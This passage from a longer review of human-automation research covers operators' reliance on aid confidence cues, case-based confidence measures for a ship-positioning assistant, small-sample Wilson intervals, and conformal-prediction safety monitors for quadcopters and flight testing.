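As in the vehicle task, people moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. Their average c was −0.54 after an answer of "orange", against an ideal of −1.19, and 0.60 after "blue", against an ideal of 1.19. Bartlett and McCarley connect this with "sluggish beta", the general tendency to adjust a threshold less than the odds justify.

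Given how the researchers generated the numbers, a reading of 2.14 meant a 99.8% chance that the aid was right, while a reading of 0.3 meant only a 71% chance. Participants couldn't have known these probabilities, because they were told only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be correct. They could still have used a simple rule, such as following the aid when the number was high and trusting their own eyes when it was low.

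*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), a later study by the same researchers, compared likelihood ratios, confidence ratings, verbal descriptions and a mixture of words and graphics. People performed about equally well with all of them, but still far below the ideal.

Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people ignored the numbers to save effort, but their comparison of average scores can't establish this. The students dispatching vehicles also showed no benefit from labels on average, yet they changed their behaviour from one mission to the next according to the label. The participants in the colour task might have done the same to some degree.

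*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) describes a later experiment in which people did the same colour task with aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Their performance came closest to the ideal with the least reliable aid, but only because the ideal way to use a very poor aid is to ignore it. In the vehicle task, "somewhat confident" advice was also right 60% of the time, so students were probably best off working out the answer themselves when they saw that label.

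### Letting operators choose how much to see

Students dispatching the vehicles had not caught more errors when the Recommender's reasoning was always on display, but they might study it more closely if they had asked to see it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which reports two experiments with 73 and 88 students, using a version of the task in which the advice was right 80% of the time. Students could choose whether to see the fuller display in 50 of the 150 missions.

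Participants chose the fuller display in only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared without delay and added little clutter. In the second experiment, 21 students never asked for it and 12 asked for it every time.

In the first experiment, students rated each mission's difficulty before choosing a display. Their ratings averaged 5.5 out of 10 for missions where they chose the fuller display and 3.9 for the others. The stakes made no significant difference. Students chose the fuller display in 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, even though a mistake in a high-risk mission cost them more of their cash bonus. An operator with this habit might not look for reasons when a decision seemed easy but a mistake would be serious.

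Having the choice didn't improve d′ or correct rejection in either experiment, and it raised reported workload in the first, perhaps because choosing takes effort. The experiments were not ideal tests of the idea, because students who always had the fuller display showed no clear overall improvement in d′ either.

The laboratory therefore combined these two experiments with four of its earlier ones. On average, the fuller display improved correct acceptance, d′ and speed, and it lowered workload and raised trust. It did not improve correct rejection, and it made people more inclined to agree with the advice. The pattern from 2024 thus appears typical of this task, at least for students with a few hours' experience.

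### Information without a recommendation

A designer could also leave out the recommendation and show only the information behind it, so that operators must decide for themselves. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tried this with 142 students, who each completed 60 vehicle missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no extra information, a second saw bars with the program's final scores for each vehicle, and a third saw how the program had calculated those scores.

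Recommendations helped students choose the right vehicle more often (in 89% of missions, versus 85% without them) and make correct decisions faster (in 16.1 seconds, versus 17.4). The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time, so students who had them were more accurate than either the program or students working alone.

Recommendations slightly reduced vigilance. After each mission, the two groups with extra information reported whether that information was accurate. They were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them, a difference that was statistically significant but hardly matters in practice. Extra information improved the choice of vehicle only when a recommendation came with it. The evidence for this pattern is weak because the benefit did not differ significantly between missions with and without recommendations.

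Showing the full calculation worked better than showing only the final scores. Students who saw it made correct decisions in 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 19.9, and they reported less workload and more trust. Gegoff and colleagues credit the graph's simple symbols with making more information quicker to read. Students who saw no extra information were faster still, at 14.2 seconds.

These averages don't show how much harm a wrong recommendation does. An earlier icing study, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared three groups of nine pilots. One group had no aid, one had a status display that described the icing condition, and one had a command display that showed what to do. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially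 with the command display. Where a wrong action could be catastrophic and there is little time to check the advice, a designer may therefore have good reason to choose a display that describes the problem and leaves the choice of action to the pilot, even if recommendations give better results on average.

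## Similar past cases as evidence: an assistant for ships that hold position by autopilot

A label such as "highly confident" gives an operator no evidence to check. A system can provide evidence by finding similar past situations and reporting how they turned out. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, developed a way to do this for dynamic positioning, the autopilot that holds a ship in place, and then interviewed operators about it.

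### Holding a ship in place

A dynamic positioning system continuously corrects a ship's position. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen explain in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (2018) that satellite receivers and gyroscopes track the ship's position and heading, while other instruments measure the wind. A computer calculates the thrust needed to counter the forces on the ship, and the thrusters supply it. Crews use these systems when drilling, laying pipes and cables, supporting divers and servicing wind farms. Kongsberg Maritime alone has installed more than 4,000, according to its *How dynamic positioning changed offshore operations forever* (2025).

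A dynamic positioning operator (DPO) has little to do until a sensor gives a false position or a thruster loses power. Hurlen and Bye (2020), in *Improving sensemaking in dynamic positioning operations*, quote an operator who called the job "99% boredom and 1% panic". They explain that the operator may have only minutes or even seconds to act in an emergency. The Nautical Institute's *Are DPOs overconfident in the technology?* describes a simulated drive-off on a tanker in which twelve alarms sounded in the 2 minutes 44 seconds between the failure and the collision.

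Bad weather often builds more slowly than that, so a program has a better chance of predicting its effects. Kongsberg's systems already use weather forecasts to help operators judge how long a ship can hold its position.

### TNO's assistant

TNO's assistant predicts the ship's drift 15 minutes ahead and advises the operator either to stay at the workstation or to feel free to leave it for other tasks. To build the prediction, Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (*ICM*, 2018) simulated two years of a small vessel holding its position, using weather records from a North Sea buoy. They trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The network classified drift as less than 5 metres, 5 to 10 metres, or more than 10 metres, and was right 96.59% of the time.

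That figure is hard to judge because the paper doesn't give the base rate of each outcome. The simulated autopilot held the ship's position almost perfectly. If the ship stayed within 5 metres in 96% of cases, a program that always predicted "less than 5 metres" would have done about as well as the network. The simulation varied the weather and added small errors to the sensor readings, but the paper mentions no thruster or power failures. An assistant trained on such data might warn of trouble from a rising wind, but it would have little basis for predicting a sudden drive-off.

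*Autonomous and remotely operated service operation vessels in wind farms* (Degrell, 2023) summarizes a TNO trial in which operators carried a tablet and a smartwatch so they could rest or do paperwork away from their station. The operators liked the idea but were reluctant to leave the bridge, and one captain said he would never let them. The operators also didn't want the software to do anything silently, and said they would trust it more if they could check why it had made a prediction.

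### Computing confidence from past cases

The network produces a score for each possible outcome, but it can give a high score to a wrong answer, and an operator can't trace the score back to anything familiar. In *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020) therefore calculate confidence outside the network. Their method works with any prediction program because it uses only the situation, the program's answer and a record of past cases.

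Suppose the network has just predicted a drift of more than 10 metres. The calculation has four steps:

1. Update the memory. The program stores past states of the ship, each with the drift that followed. The memory has a fixed size, so in the simplest scheme each new case replaces the oldest.
2. Select similar cases. The program measures the distance between the present state and every stored state, and picks the *k* nearest. Statisticians call these the nearest neighbours.
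3. Separate the cases. Those in which the ship drifted more than 10 metres support the prediction, and all the others count against it.
4. Compute the confidence from the two groups.

The distance is usually Euclidean, which is straight-line distance extended to any number of measurements. If one state has a wind of 12 metres per second and waves of 2 metres, and another has 15 and 6, the differences are 3 and 4, so the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The choice of measurements and units therefore affects which states count as similar.

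The number of neighbours also affects how useful the measure is. With only two, the simplest version can take three values, so a slight change in the wind can make it jump. If the number is very large, the selection includes nearly every case in memory, and the result reflects how the ship usually behaves instead of how it behaves in conditions like the current ones. Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and heart-disease diagnoses, and ten neighbours worked best for both.

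In the simplest version, every neighbour counts equally. If S⁺ is the number of cases that support the prediction and S⁻ is the number against it, the measure is:

> C = (S⁺ − S⁻) ÷ k

It runs from −1, when every similar case contradicts the prediction, to +1, when they all support it.

A distance-weighted version gives closer cases more influence. Each case gets a weight that shrinks as its distance, d, grows:

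> weight = exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)
>
> C = (total supporting weight − total opposing weight) ÷ total weight

Here exp is the exponential function, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The weight is 1 for a case identical to the present state, 0.61 for a case at distance σ, and 0.14 for a case at distance 2σ. The most refined version sets σ to the neighbours' average distance from the present state.

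Suppose 15 of 20 neighbours support the prediction and lie at a distance of 12, while the 5 that oppose it lie at a distance of 4. The average distance is 10, so each supporting neighbour has a weight of 0.49 and each opposing neighbour 0.92. The totals are about 7.3 and 4.6, which give a C of 0.23. With equal weights, C would be 0.5. The weighted value is lower because the neighbours most like the present state oppose the prediction.

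Dividing by the total weight has a drawback. If all 20 neighbours were ten times further away, σ would grow by the same factor and C would not change, so an operator would also need to see the distances to know that the "similar" cases were not very similar.

### The contents of the memory

Replacing old cases with new ones lets the measure adapt. When van der Waa and colleagues abruptly changed the pattern in artificial data after 100 cases, the measure adjusted almost as well as a prediction program retrained after every case.

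On a working ship, though, the operator's actions affect the cases stored in memory. If the operator heeds a warning and prevents the drift, the program may store the case as "no drift" and then assign lower confidence to the next correct warning. Leaving out every case in which the operator stepped in would also distort the memory, because operators step in mostly when the ship is in danger.

The 2018 version of the measure chose its cases more selectively, favouring those that were recorded some time apart, differed from those already stored, and had outcomes that were rare in the memory. This gives the program some examples of serious drift to compare with, but it also overrepresents them. Suppose serious drift follows 1% of real states, but the memory holds equal numbers of drifting and steady cases. Each steady case in the memory then stands for 99 times as many real ones as each drifting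 case. If 15 of 20 neighbours drifted, the real chance of drift would be 15 ÷ (15 + 5 × 99), or about 3%. A designer who stores cases this way has to correct the count before showing it.

### When a confidence of 0.5 means 75%

With 15 cases for the prediction and 5 against, the simplest measure is (15 − 5) ÷ 20 = 0.5. Yet the prediction matches the outcome in 15 of the 20 cases, a success rate of 75%. The measure gives the surplus of supporting evidence, not the chance of being right. For the unweighted measure, this formula converts one into the other:

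> success rate = (C + 1) ÷ 2

A coin toss between two outcomes would have a C of zero, but an operator who saw "confidence 0.5" or "confidence 50%" would probably think the prediction was no better than a coin toss. A display should therefore convert 0.5 to 75%, or show "15 of 20", which also makes clear how few cases the figure is based on. The 2018 version used a scale from 0 to 1, on which the same 20 cases would give 0.75 if all had equal weight.

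Negative values are even easier to misread. With only two possible outcomes, a negative C means that the similar cases favour the other one, but the ship assistant has three, so even the most common outcome can have a negative C. If the ship drifted more than 10 metres in 9 of 20 similar cases, 5 to 10 metres in 6 and less than 5 metres in 5, C for the worst outcome is −0.1.

Van der Waa and colleagues also propose a template that puts the counts into words. Filled in for the ship, it would read roughly like this:

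> I am 0.5 confident that the ship will drift more than 10 metres, based on 20 similar past cases. This prediction was correct in 15 of them and would have been incorrect in 5.

The formula counts only what the ship did afterwards in the 20 similar cases and ignores what the network predicted. The message would be the same if the network had missed all 15 drifts. A reader might still take it to mean that the assistant had made the same prediction 20 times and been right 15 times. The network's own record in similar conditions would be a separate and useful figure.

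With the weighted version, the numbers in the message also no longer match. In the example with closer opposing cases, the operator would read "0.23 confident" followed by "15 of 20" and be unable to calculate either number from the other.

The same count, 15 of 20 similar cases, can also accompany very different risks. If the assistant predicts a drift of more than 10 metres, the 15 supporting cases all ended badly, so the negative-outcome rate is 75%. If it advises that the operator can safely leave, the other 5 cases ended in some drift, so the rate is 25%. Few captains would accept a one-in-four chance of the ship drifting while the operator was away, but "75% confident that you can leave" may sound reassuring. A better message for that advice would be "the ship drifted in 5 of 20 similar cases".

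### The 87% accuracy figure

Van der Waa and colleagues report that the measure was 87% accurate on the ship assistant's predictions. They count the measure as accurate when it is zero or above and the prediction is right, or below zero and the prediction is wrong.

By that definition, a program that always reported confidence would be accurate exactly as often as the network was right, which was 96.59% of the time on the test data from 2018. The 87% may come from different data, so the measure didn't necessarily do worse than such a program. But the 87% means little without the network's success rate on the same cases.

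The definition also treats a C of 0.01 the same as a C of 0.99, so it doesn't test calibration.

In the 2018 study, the case-based confidence measure was more accurate on the ship data than a rival measure that estimated the chance of an error from the gap between the network's two highest scores. It needed only about 20 stored cases to do well. On the digits and heart-disease data, it was about as accurate as the prediction programs' own confidence scores. These results suggest that designers can make confidence traceable to past cases without losing much accuracy.

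### Interviews with ship operators

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and Neerincx (2018), in *The design and validation of an intuitive confidence measure*, asked five maritime professionals about three ways of calculating confidence. The first used similar past cases, the second used a statistical model trained to predict when the network would be right, and the third used the network's own score. The participants used the assistant in a simulation of their workplace, then heard explanations of each method, saw examples, and explained the methods in their own words.

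All five believed they had at least a basic grasp of every method. The interviewer and a machine-learning expert rated their explanations and disagreed about the second and third. The participants struggled with the idea that a program can store knowledge as numerical settings. They found it easier to follow a confidence figure based on past situations, and most could explain that method accurately, although one didn't understand the written description.

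Three of the five leaned towards the trained statistical model, although it was not the method they understood best. Nearly all had misunderstood it as a mixture of the other two. When they explained a confidence figure themselves, their explanations resembled the similar-case method.

The 2020 paper, which summarizes the same interviews, lists a somewhat different set of methods and reports that operators preferred the network's own score. This score comes from softmax, a formula that turns raw outputs into numbers adding up to 100%. Both papers report that the operators favoured something more complex than the method they could explain. According to the later paper, the operators found confidence hard to estimate in their own work and so expected a good measure to be complicated. Some thought past cases alone were too simple to be accurate and wanted to combine them with softmax.

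Complexity is a poor guide to a method's accuracy, so a designer could instead show operators how each method performed in tests. The operators' preferences also depended on the question. When they saw explanations of particular predictions, they tended to prefer those that referred to past cases.

Two of the five saw no use for any confidence figure and thought the assistant should always be right or show nothing. No prediction program can meet that standard, and one that showed only near-certain predictions would miss many real drifts.

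### A survey about a self-driving car

For the 2020 paper, van der Waa and colleagues also surveyed 40 people online. Participants imagined that they had owned a self-driving car for several years. On a familiar road, the car advises them to switch on automatic driving and gives its confidence. The researchers asked what would matter to them in deciding whether to follow this advice.

They rated their past experience with the car's advice as more important than understanding how the car calculated its confidence. They also rated predictions about the road ahead, such as the weather, as more important than understanding the calculation. The ratings for predictions and past experience did not differ significantly.

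Participants then ranked five versions of the message. One gave no extra information, one summarized past experience, and one gave the same summary plus a specific occasion when the advice had been wrong. Of the other two, one described the present situation and one described the expected situation. Participants ranked the summary alone above the summary with the specific occasion, the description of the expected situation and the message with no extra information. Its ranking did not differ significantly from that of the description of the present situation.

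According to the paper's conclusion, participants especially liked explanations that highlighted specific experiences, but in its survey, adding one made the message less popular. The reason is unclear from the survey because the only specific experience participants saw was a failure. They may have disliked reading about a failure rather than about a single case. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. They argue that a display should include the contradictory cases anyway, because people tend to overlook them.

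### Individual cases and summary rates

The survey's two versions use different kinds of evidence. Cancro and colleagues distinguish case-based information, which shows individual past cases, from historic performance, which combines many results into a statistic. "Correct in 15 of 20 similar cases" is historic performance, even though the program found it by looking up individual cases.

An operator needs a summary rate to weigh the cost of stopping a job against the risk of continuing, and a single past case can't provide one, however similar it is. But the operator can only check whether the past cases are fairly compared with the present situation by looking at them individually.

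Some systems in Cancro and colleagues' survey show two cases, the closest one with the predicted outcome and the closest one with a different outcome. This makes it easy to see what might change the outcome, but the pair looks the same whether the full count is 15 to 5 or 19 to 1. A display that uses such pairs should show the count next to them.

Van der Waa and colleagues suggest showing all the cases at once in a parallel-coordinates plot. It has one vertical scale for each measurement, such as wind speed or wave height, and each past case is a line that crosses all the scales. Suppose the lines for the 5 cases without serious drift all cross the wave-height scale below 2 metres, and the waves around the ship are now 4 metres high. The operator would have reason to think the risk is higher than 75%, although 5 cases can share a feature by chance. Reading such a plot takes time, so it would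 suit a warning 15 minutes ahead better than an alarm that requires action within seconds.

### Decisions after an interruption

The interviews and the survey measured understanding and preference, not whether operators decide better when they see case counts. The 2020 paper leaves the effect on task performance to future research. Schuler's earlier drone experiment gives reason for caution, because students earned similar total scores whether they saw a detector's record as counts, as percentages or not at all. However, those figures covered all of the detector's past judgments, not just similar ones.

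TNO did test decisions with a different aid for the same job. Van der Kleij and colleagues had 22 students monitor nine readings from a simulated dynamic positioning system, including wind strength, thruster power and distance from the target position. When an alarm sounded, the students had to choose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the ship. In some scenarios, they spent the two minutes before the alarm on an unrelated task. In some scenarios, the display used arrows to mark readings that had risen or fallen significantly.

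After an interruption, students chose the right response 78% of the time with the arrows and 58% without them. With the arrows, their correct responses were slightly faster (23.9 seconds compared with 26.4), and they reported less mental effort. Students who had watched the display throughout needed only about 15 seconds, so the arrows did not make up for the time lost returning to the task.

An operator called back to the bridge by TNO's assistant would be in much the same position as the interrupted students. A count of similar past cases could help the operator decide whether to take the call seriously, but it wouldn't show what had changed while they were away.

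The arrows did not help students who had been watching all along. These students were right 70% of the time with the arrows and 80% without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Van der Kleij and colleagues therefore ask whether such an aid should always be on or appear only when an operator needs to catch up.

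## How far a count of similar states can be trusted: small samples and flight-test warnings

A display that reads "30% of similar states ended badly" might be summarising 10 past states or 400. Ten states are much weaker evidence, because a single extra bad outcome would move the rate by ten percentage points. An operator therefore needs the count as well as the rate, and preferably a range for the true risk:

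| Similar states that ended badly | Rate | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| 12 of 40 | 30% | 18–45% |
| 120 of 400 | 30% | 26–35% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 0–11% |

These ranges are 95% Wilson intervals. If someone drew many sets of similar states and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

### Calculating the range

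If n is the number of similar states, p is the share that ended badly and z is 1.96 (the value for 95%), the two ends of the Wilson interval are:

> [p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

For 12 of 40, this gives (0.348 ± 0.150) ÷ 1.096, or 18% to 45%.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), which fails for small counts. For 1 bad outcome in 10, it gives a range from −9% to 29%. For 0 in 30, the range has no width, as if 30 good outcomes had proved the risk to be zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this formula and the Wilson interval on simulated data with known true rates. Even with 100 cases, the textbook formula's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did well at every sample size, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as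 equally likely. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) also recommended the Wilson interval for small samples, and roboticists now use it too. In *VoLo* (2026), for example, each robot system had 42 trials, and one succeeded in 14% of them, with a Wilson interval of about 7% to 28%.

When a record of n cases contains no bad outcomes, their true rate could still be as high as 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons who have never seen a particular complication. They give it for samples larger than 30, but it works fairly well at 30, where it gives 10%. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of 30 good outcomes in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

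A small count can justify stopping a job more easily than continuing it. In the earlier ship example, breaking off was worthwhile at any risk above 5%. Three bad outcomes in ten similar states are enough for that decision, since even the low end of the range is 11%. Thirty good outcomes with no bad ones don't rule out a risk above 5%. By the surgeons' rule, that would take about 60.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software for evaluating AI systems that reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15. A ship's display with the same cut-off would hide the 3 bad outcomes in 10, which the operator would want to know. Showing the count with its wide uncertainty range would be better.

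The Wilson interval also does not account for the base rate. If a ship loses position in one ten-minute period in a thousand, an operator who sees 0 bad outcomes in 30 has good reason to think the risk is far below 10%. A Bayesian calculation can include the base rate and produce a narrower range. Bowyer and colleagues caution that this range is only as good as the prior knowledge used, which is often unreliable. Here, the overall base rate could understate the risk, because the monitor may have picked those 30 states for resembling an unusually bad night.

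### Faults that a large count can hide

The Wilson formula assumes that the similar states are independent draws with the same chance of ending badly. It accounts for random variation in the sample, but it can't correct for errors that arise when these assumptions are false, and neither can collecting more states of the same kind.

A poor distance measure can group states that have very different risks. Suppose a ship's monitor matches past states on wind and waves but not on power supply. It finds 400 matches, of which 120 ended in a loss of position. The loss occurred in 90 of the 100 matches with a generator out of service and in 30 of the 300 with full power. The monitor reports a risk of 30%, with a range of 26–35%, but the real risk is about 90% if a generator is out of service and 10% if not. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*,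 warn that a poor choice of measurements or distance can make prediction impossible. They suggest looking at the neighbours of cases that the method got wrong, which often shows what the measure has left out.

Designers can also inflate the count by accepting less similar states. A monitor that always retrieves the 40 nearest states will show "40" even when no recorded state resembles the present one. If the monitor instead counts every state within a fixed distance, the count falls when the situation is unfamiliar. It may fall to zero, especially if the states are as varied as business records.

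Many of the states may come from one event. A recorder that stores the ship's condition every ten seconds will store 120 states during a 20-minute squall. If the ship was in trouble throughout, that squall could account for all 120 bad outcomes in "120 of 400". If the other 280 states came from seven quiet periods, the 400 states cover only eight events, one of them bad. The rate by event is 12.5%, with a range of 2–47%.

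Bowyer and colleagues studied the same problem in tests where a language model answers several questions about one passage of text. With small samples, Wilson intervals and intervals from a standard correction for grouped data both contained the true rate less often than they should. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave intervals that contained it as often as intended. A simpler remedy for a ship's display is to keep one state per event, or at least to show the number of separate events beside the count.

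Past interventions can make dangerous states look safe, as they could in the memory of TNO's ship assistant. A display could list these interventions separately. Suppose 12 of 40 similar states ended in a loss of position, the operator stepped in during 9 others, and 19 ended well without help. Without intervention, the loss rate would be between 30% (12/40), if none of the 9 interventions was necessary, and 53% (21/40), if all of them were. The small sample adds further uncertainty to this range.

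Finally, the system may have changed since the monitor recorded the states. New control software could make last year's failures impossible and introduce others. Gradual changes can also make old data unrepresentative. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which tests a monitor for two-armed robots, lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operators' behaviour among the causes. If the display shows the dates of the similar states, the operator can at least tell how many are older than the last major change.

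### How people read "12 of 40"

People tend to underestimate how much small samples vary, a bias that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called belief in the law of small numbers. According to *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, even many scientists share it. But the research reviewed in *How do students reason about statistical sampling with computer simulations?* indicates that most people correctly expect larger samples to be more accurate. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, people with doctorates rated their confidence in studies at an average of 72.5 when the samples were large and 49.8 when they were small.

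An operator will therefore probably trust "12 of 40" more than "3 of 10", but may not realise that even with 12 of 40, the true risk could be as low as 18% or as high as 45%. If the display shows this range, the operator doesn't have to guess it.

The count can also change how large the risk seems. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* describes an experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein in which most participants preferred an 8-in-100 chance of winning to a 1-in-10 chance, although 1 in 10 is better. This is ratio bias, the tendency to judge a chance as greater when larger numbers express it. A related error, denominator neglect, is paying too much attention to the number of bad outcomes and too little to the total. Both could make "120 of 400" feel more dangerous than "3 of 10", although each is 30%. If so, the risk would seem to rise simply because the monitor had collected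 more data.

A percentage beside the count makes it easier to see that the risk is the same. Visual aids can also reduce denominator neglect, according to studies reviewed in *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012), although the benefit depended on how well people could read graphs. An icon array, a common visual aid, draws one symbol per case. It should include all 40 states, with the 12 bad ones coloured in. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, a review by Ancker, Benda and colleagues, found that showing only the bad outcomes changes how likely they seem.

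The wording should also state what the numbers refer to. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids for patients, recommends giving the group and the time period along with the chance, as in "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". For the ship, that could be:

> The ship lost position within 10 minutes in 12 of 40 similar states (30%, plausible range 18–45%). The 40 states come from 22 separate days.

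Most of this research involved patients, students or members of the public, who had more time to read than an operator facing an alarm. Ancker and colleagues add that the evidence on how formats affect risk perception is much better than the evidence on how they affect behaviour. A ship's operator might read the improved message correctly and still make the same decision.

### Warning when the present state resembles a failure

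Calculating a negative-outcome rate requires examples of both good and bad outcomes. The monitor in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) instead gives an alert whenever the present state is within a set distance of any recorded failure, so the main task is choosing that distance.

They use conformal prediction, a family of methods that set a threshold from past data so that a chosen kind of error stays below a chosen rate. The designer first picks a permitted miss rate, ε, which is the share of failures that may occur without an alert. If there are N recorded failures, the monitor then works as follows:

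1. For each recorded failure, measure the distance to the nearest other failure.
2. Sort these N distances from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number. The k-th smallest distance is the threshold.
4. During operation, alert whenever the present state is within the threshold distance of any recorded failure.

With 50 failures and a permitted miss rate of 10%, k is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, rounded up to 46. If the 46th smallest distance is 2.3, the monitor alerts whenever the current state is within 2.3 of a recorded failure.

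To see why this works, imagine that the next failure joins the list as number 51. If it arises under the same conditions as the others, there is no reason to expect it to be more isolated than they are. Its distance to its nearest neighbour is equally likely to take any of the 51 ranks, so the chance that it falls among the 46 smallest is 46/51, or 90.2%. (Strictly, adding the new failure could shorten some of the other distances. The monitor uses the old ones, which can only make the threshold more generous, so it still catches at least 90% of failures on average.)

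With N recorded failures, the permitted miss rate can't be lower than 1/(N + 1), which is about 2% for 50 failures. A designer who wants a 1% miss rate needs at least 99 failures, and a well-run ship may not have that many on record. The 10% miss rate is also an average over the sets of 50 failures the designer might have collected, so an unlucky set could produce a monitor that misses 15% of failures.

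The choice of distance measure affects how often the monitor raises false alarms, but not the guarantee. Feldman and colleagues reduce false alarms by also using safe states. Their score is the squared distance to the nearest failure minus the squared distance to the nearest safe state, and a low score means danger. A state 2 units from the nearest failure and 5 from the nearest safe state scores 4 − 25 = −21. The rule for choosing the threshold is the same, with scores in place of distances.

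### Quadcopters and a human with a stop button

Feldman and colleagues first tested the monitor on a simulated quadcopter whose controller had no information about obstacles. The quadcopter crashed in 52% of its demonstration flights. The researchers built the monitor 20 times, each time from 25 new crashes and the safe flights collected alongside them, and tested it on 500 further flights. The share of flights that crashed without an alert stayed within the promised limit. Using both safe and unsafe states produced fewer false alarms than using either kind alone. The monitor also distinguished safe flights from unsafe ones better than most of the standard machine-learning methods they tried, and about as well as the best, a random forest adjusted for the imbalance between safe and unsafe cases.

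In another test, a quadcopter steered by camera images had to fly through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The monitor counted each stopped flight as a failure and recorded only the state at the moment of stopping. This avoids two of the faults described above, because an intervention can't make a dangerous state look safe and a long failure can't add many states to the record. However, the monitor now predicts when this particular person would press stop. For people with different standards, the researchers suggest checking whether the danger region built from one person's stops covers the other's, and keeping the regions separate if it does not.

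In the camera test, the researchers compared several ways of compressing each image into a shorter list of numbers before measuring distances. All of them kept the miss rate within its limit, but simple statistical compression caused fewer false alarms than a neural network trained on the same few flights or a large ready-made image model.

### When the next failure is a new kind

The guarantee assumes that new failures come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Feldman and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by changing how often the quadcopter started on each side of the room, and therefore which obstacles it hit. When a quarter of the starts used to build the monitor were on one side, the monitor worked well even if every test flight began there. When none of them were on that side, missed failures rose sharply as test flights from there became more common.

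They also give a worst-case limit. If d measures how much the new failures differ from the old ones, from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for no overlap, then:

> miss rate ≤ ε + [N ÷ (N + 1)] × (2d − d²)

Suppose one new failure in ten is of a kind missing from the record, so d is 0.1. With 50 failures and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the limit rises to about 29%. The formula is cautious, since a monitor that missed every failure of the new kind and 10% of the rest would have a miss rate of 19%. But the operator would still face about twice as many missed failures as the display indicated, and could not tell this from the display.

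Acting on the warnings can create new kinds of failure. When the controller had to keep out of the danger region at all times, the quadcopter still collided in 32% of test flights, and the crashes moved to the corners of obstacles, just outside the region. Collisions fell to 14% when the controller instead flew normally until its planned path entered the region, then steered back towards the path of an earlier safe flight. This was probably because the quadcopter stayed in familiar conditions until the alert.

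According to *SAFECAST* (2026), most robot monitors have a similar weakness because their designers generally calibrate them under the original conditions. Its experiments suggest that training and calibrating a monitor on deliberately altered situations can make it more robust. This helps only with changes the designer thought to include.

### No limit on false alarms

The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so even a monitor that alerted constantly would satisfy it. How much false alarms matter depends on the base rate, as with the airport detector. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of safe cases. If 52% of cases end in failure, as with the quadcopter, about 95% of its alerts are correct. If only one case in a thousand ends in failure, as in the ship example, about 2% of its alerts are correct.

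Designers can use conformal prediction to limit false alarms instead. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describe robot monitors whose alert thresholds are set using successful runs. If conditions stay the same, no more than a chosen share of future successful runs will trigger an alert. This approach suits systems that have rarely failed, because setting the threshold requires no failures, but it does not guarantee a limit on misses. Where a missed failure could kill someone, limiting misses seems the better choice, though operators who hear too many false alarms may stop responding to alarms altogether.

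### Flight tests and a quarter of a second

Test pilots fly demanding manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers don't yet fully understand, and they need to know when to abort. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) adapted the quadcopter monitor for this purpose in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*. They simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second. They varied the aircraft's characteristics randomly between runs and counted a run as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached half that of gravity.

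The researchers collected 50 unsafe runs and took the data from 0.25 seconds before each failure. A simple linear model used the last three readings to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds later. The monitor compared that prediction with those made before recorded failures and during safe runs. This builds in a lead time that was missing from the quadcopter monitor's guarantee, which counted an alert at the moment of failure as a success.

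The pilot would see a p-value, a number between 0 and 1, and abort if it rose above the permitted miss rate. With 50 recorded failures, the p-value is (k + 1)/51, where k is the number of those failures that score at least as high as the present state. If k is 20, the p-value is 21/51, or about 0.41. A higher p-value means that the present state looks more like a typical failure, but a pilot could easily misread 0.41 as a 41% risk of failing. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, the alert would first sound at about 0.12, which might look too low to justify aborting. A plain "abort" signal or a scale without numbers might be safer for a pilot with no time to think about definitions.

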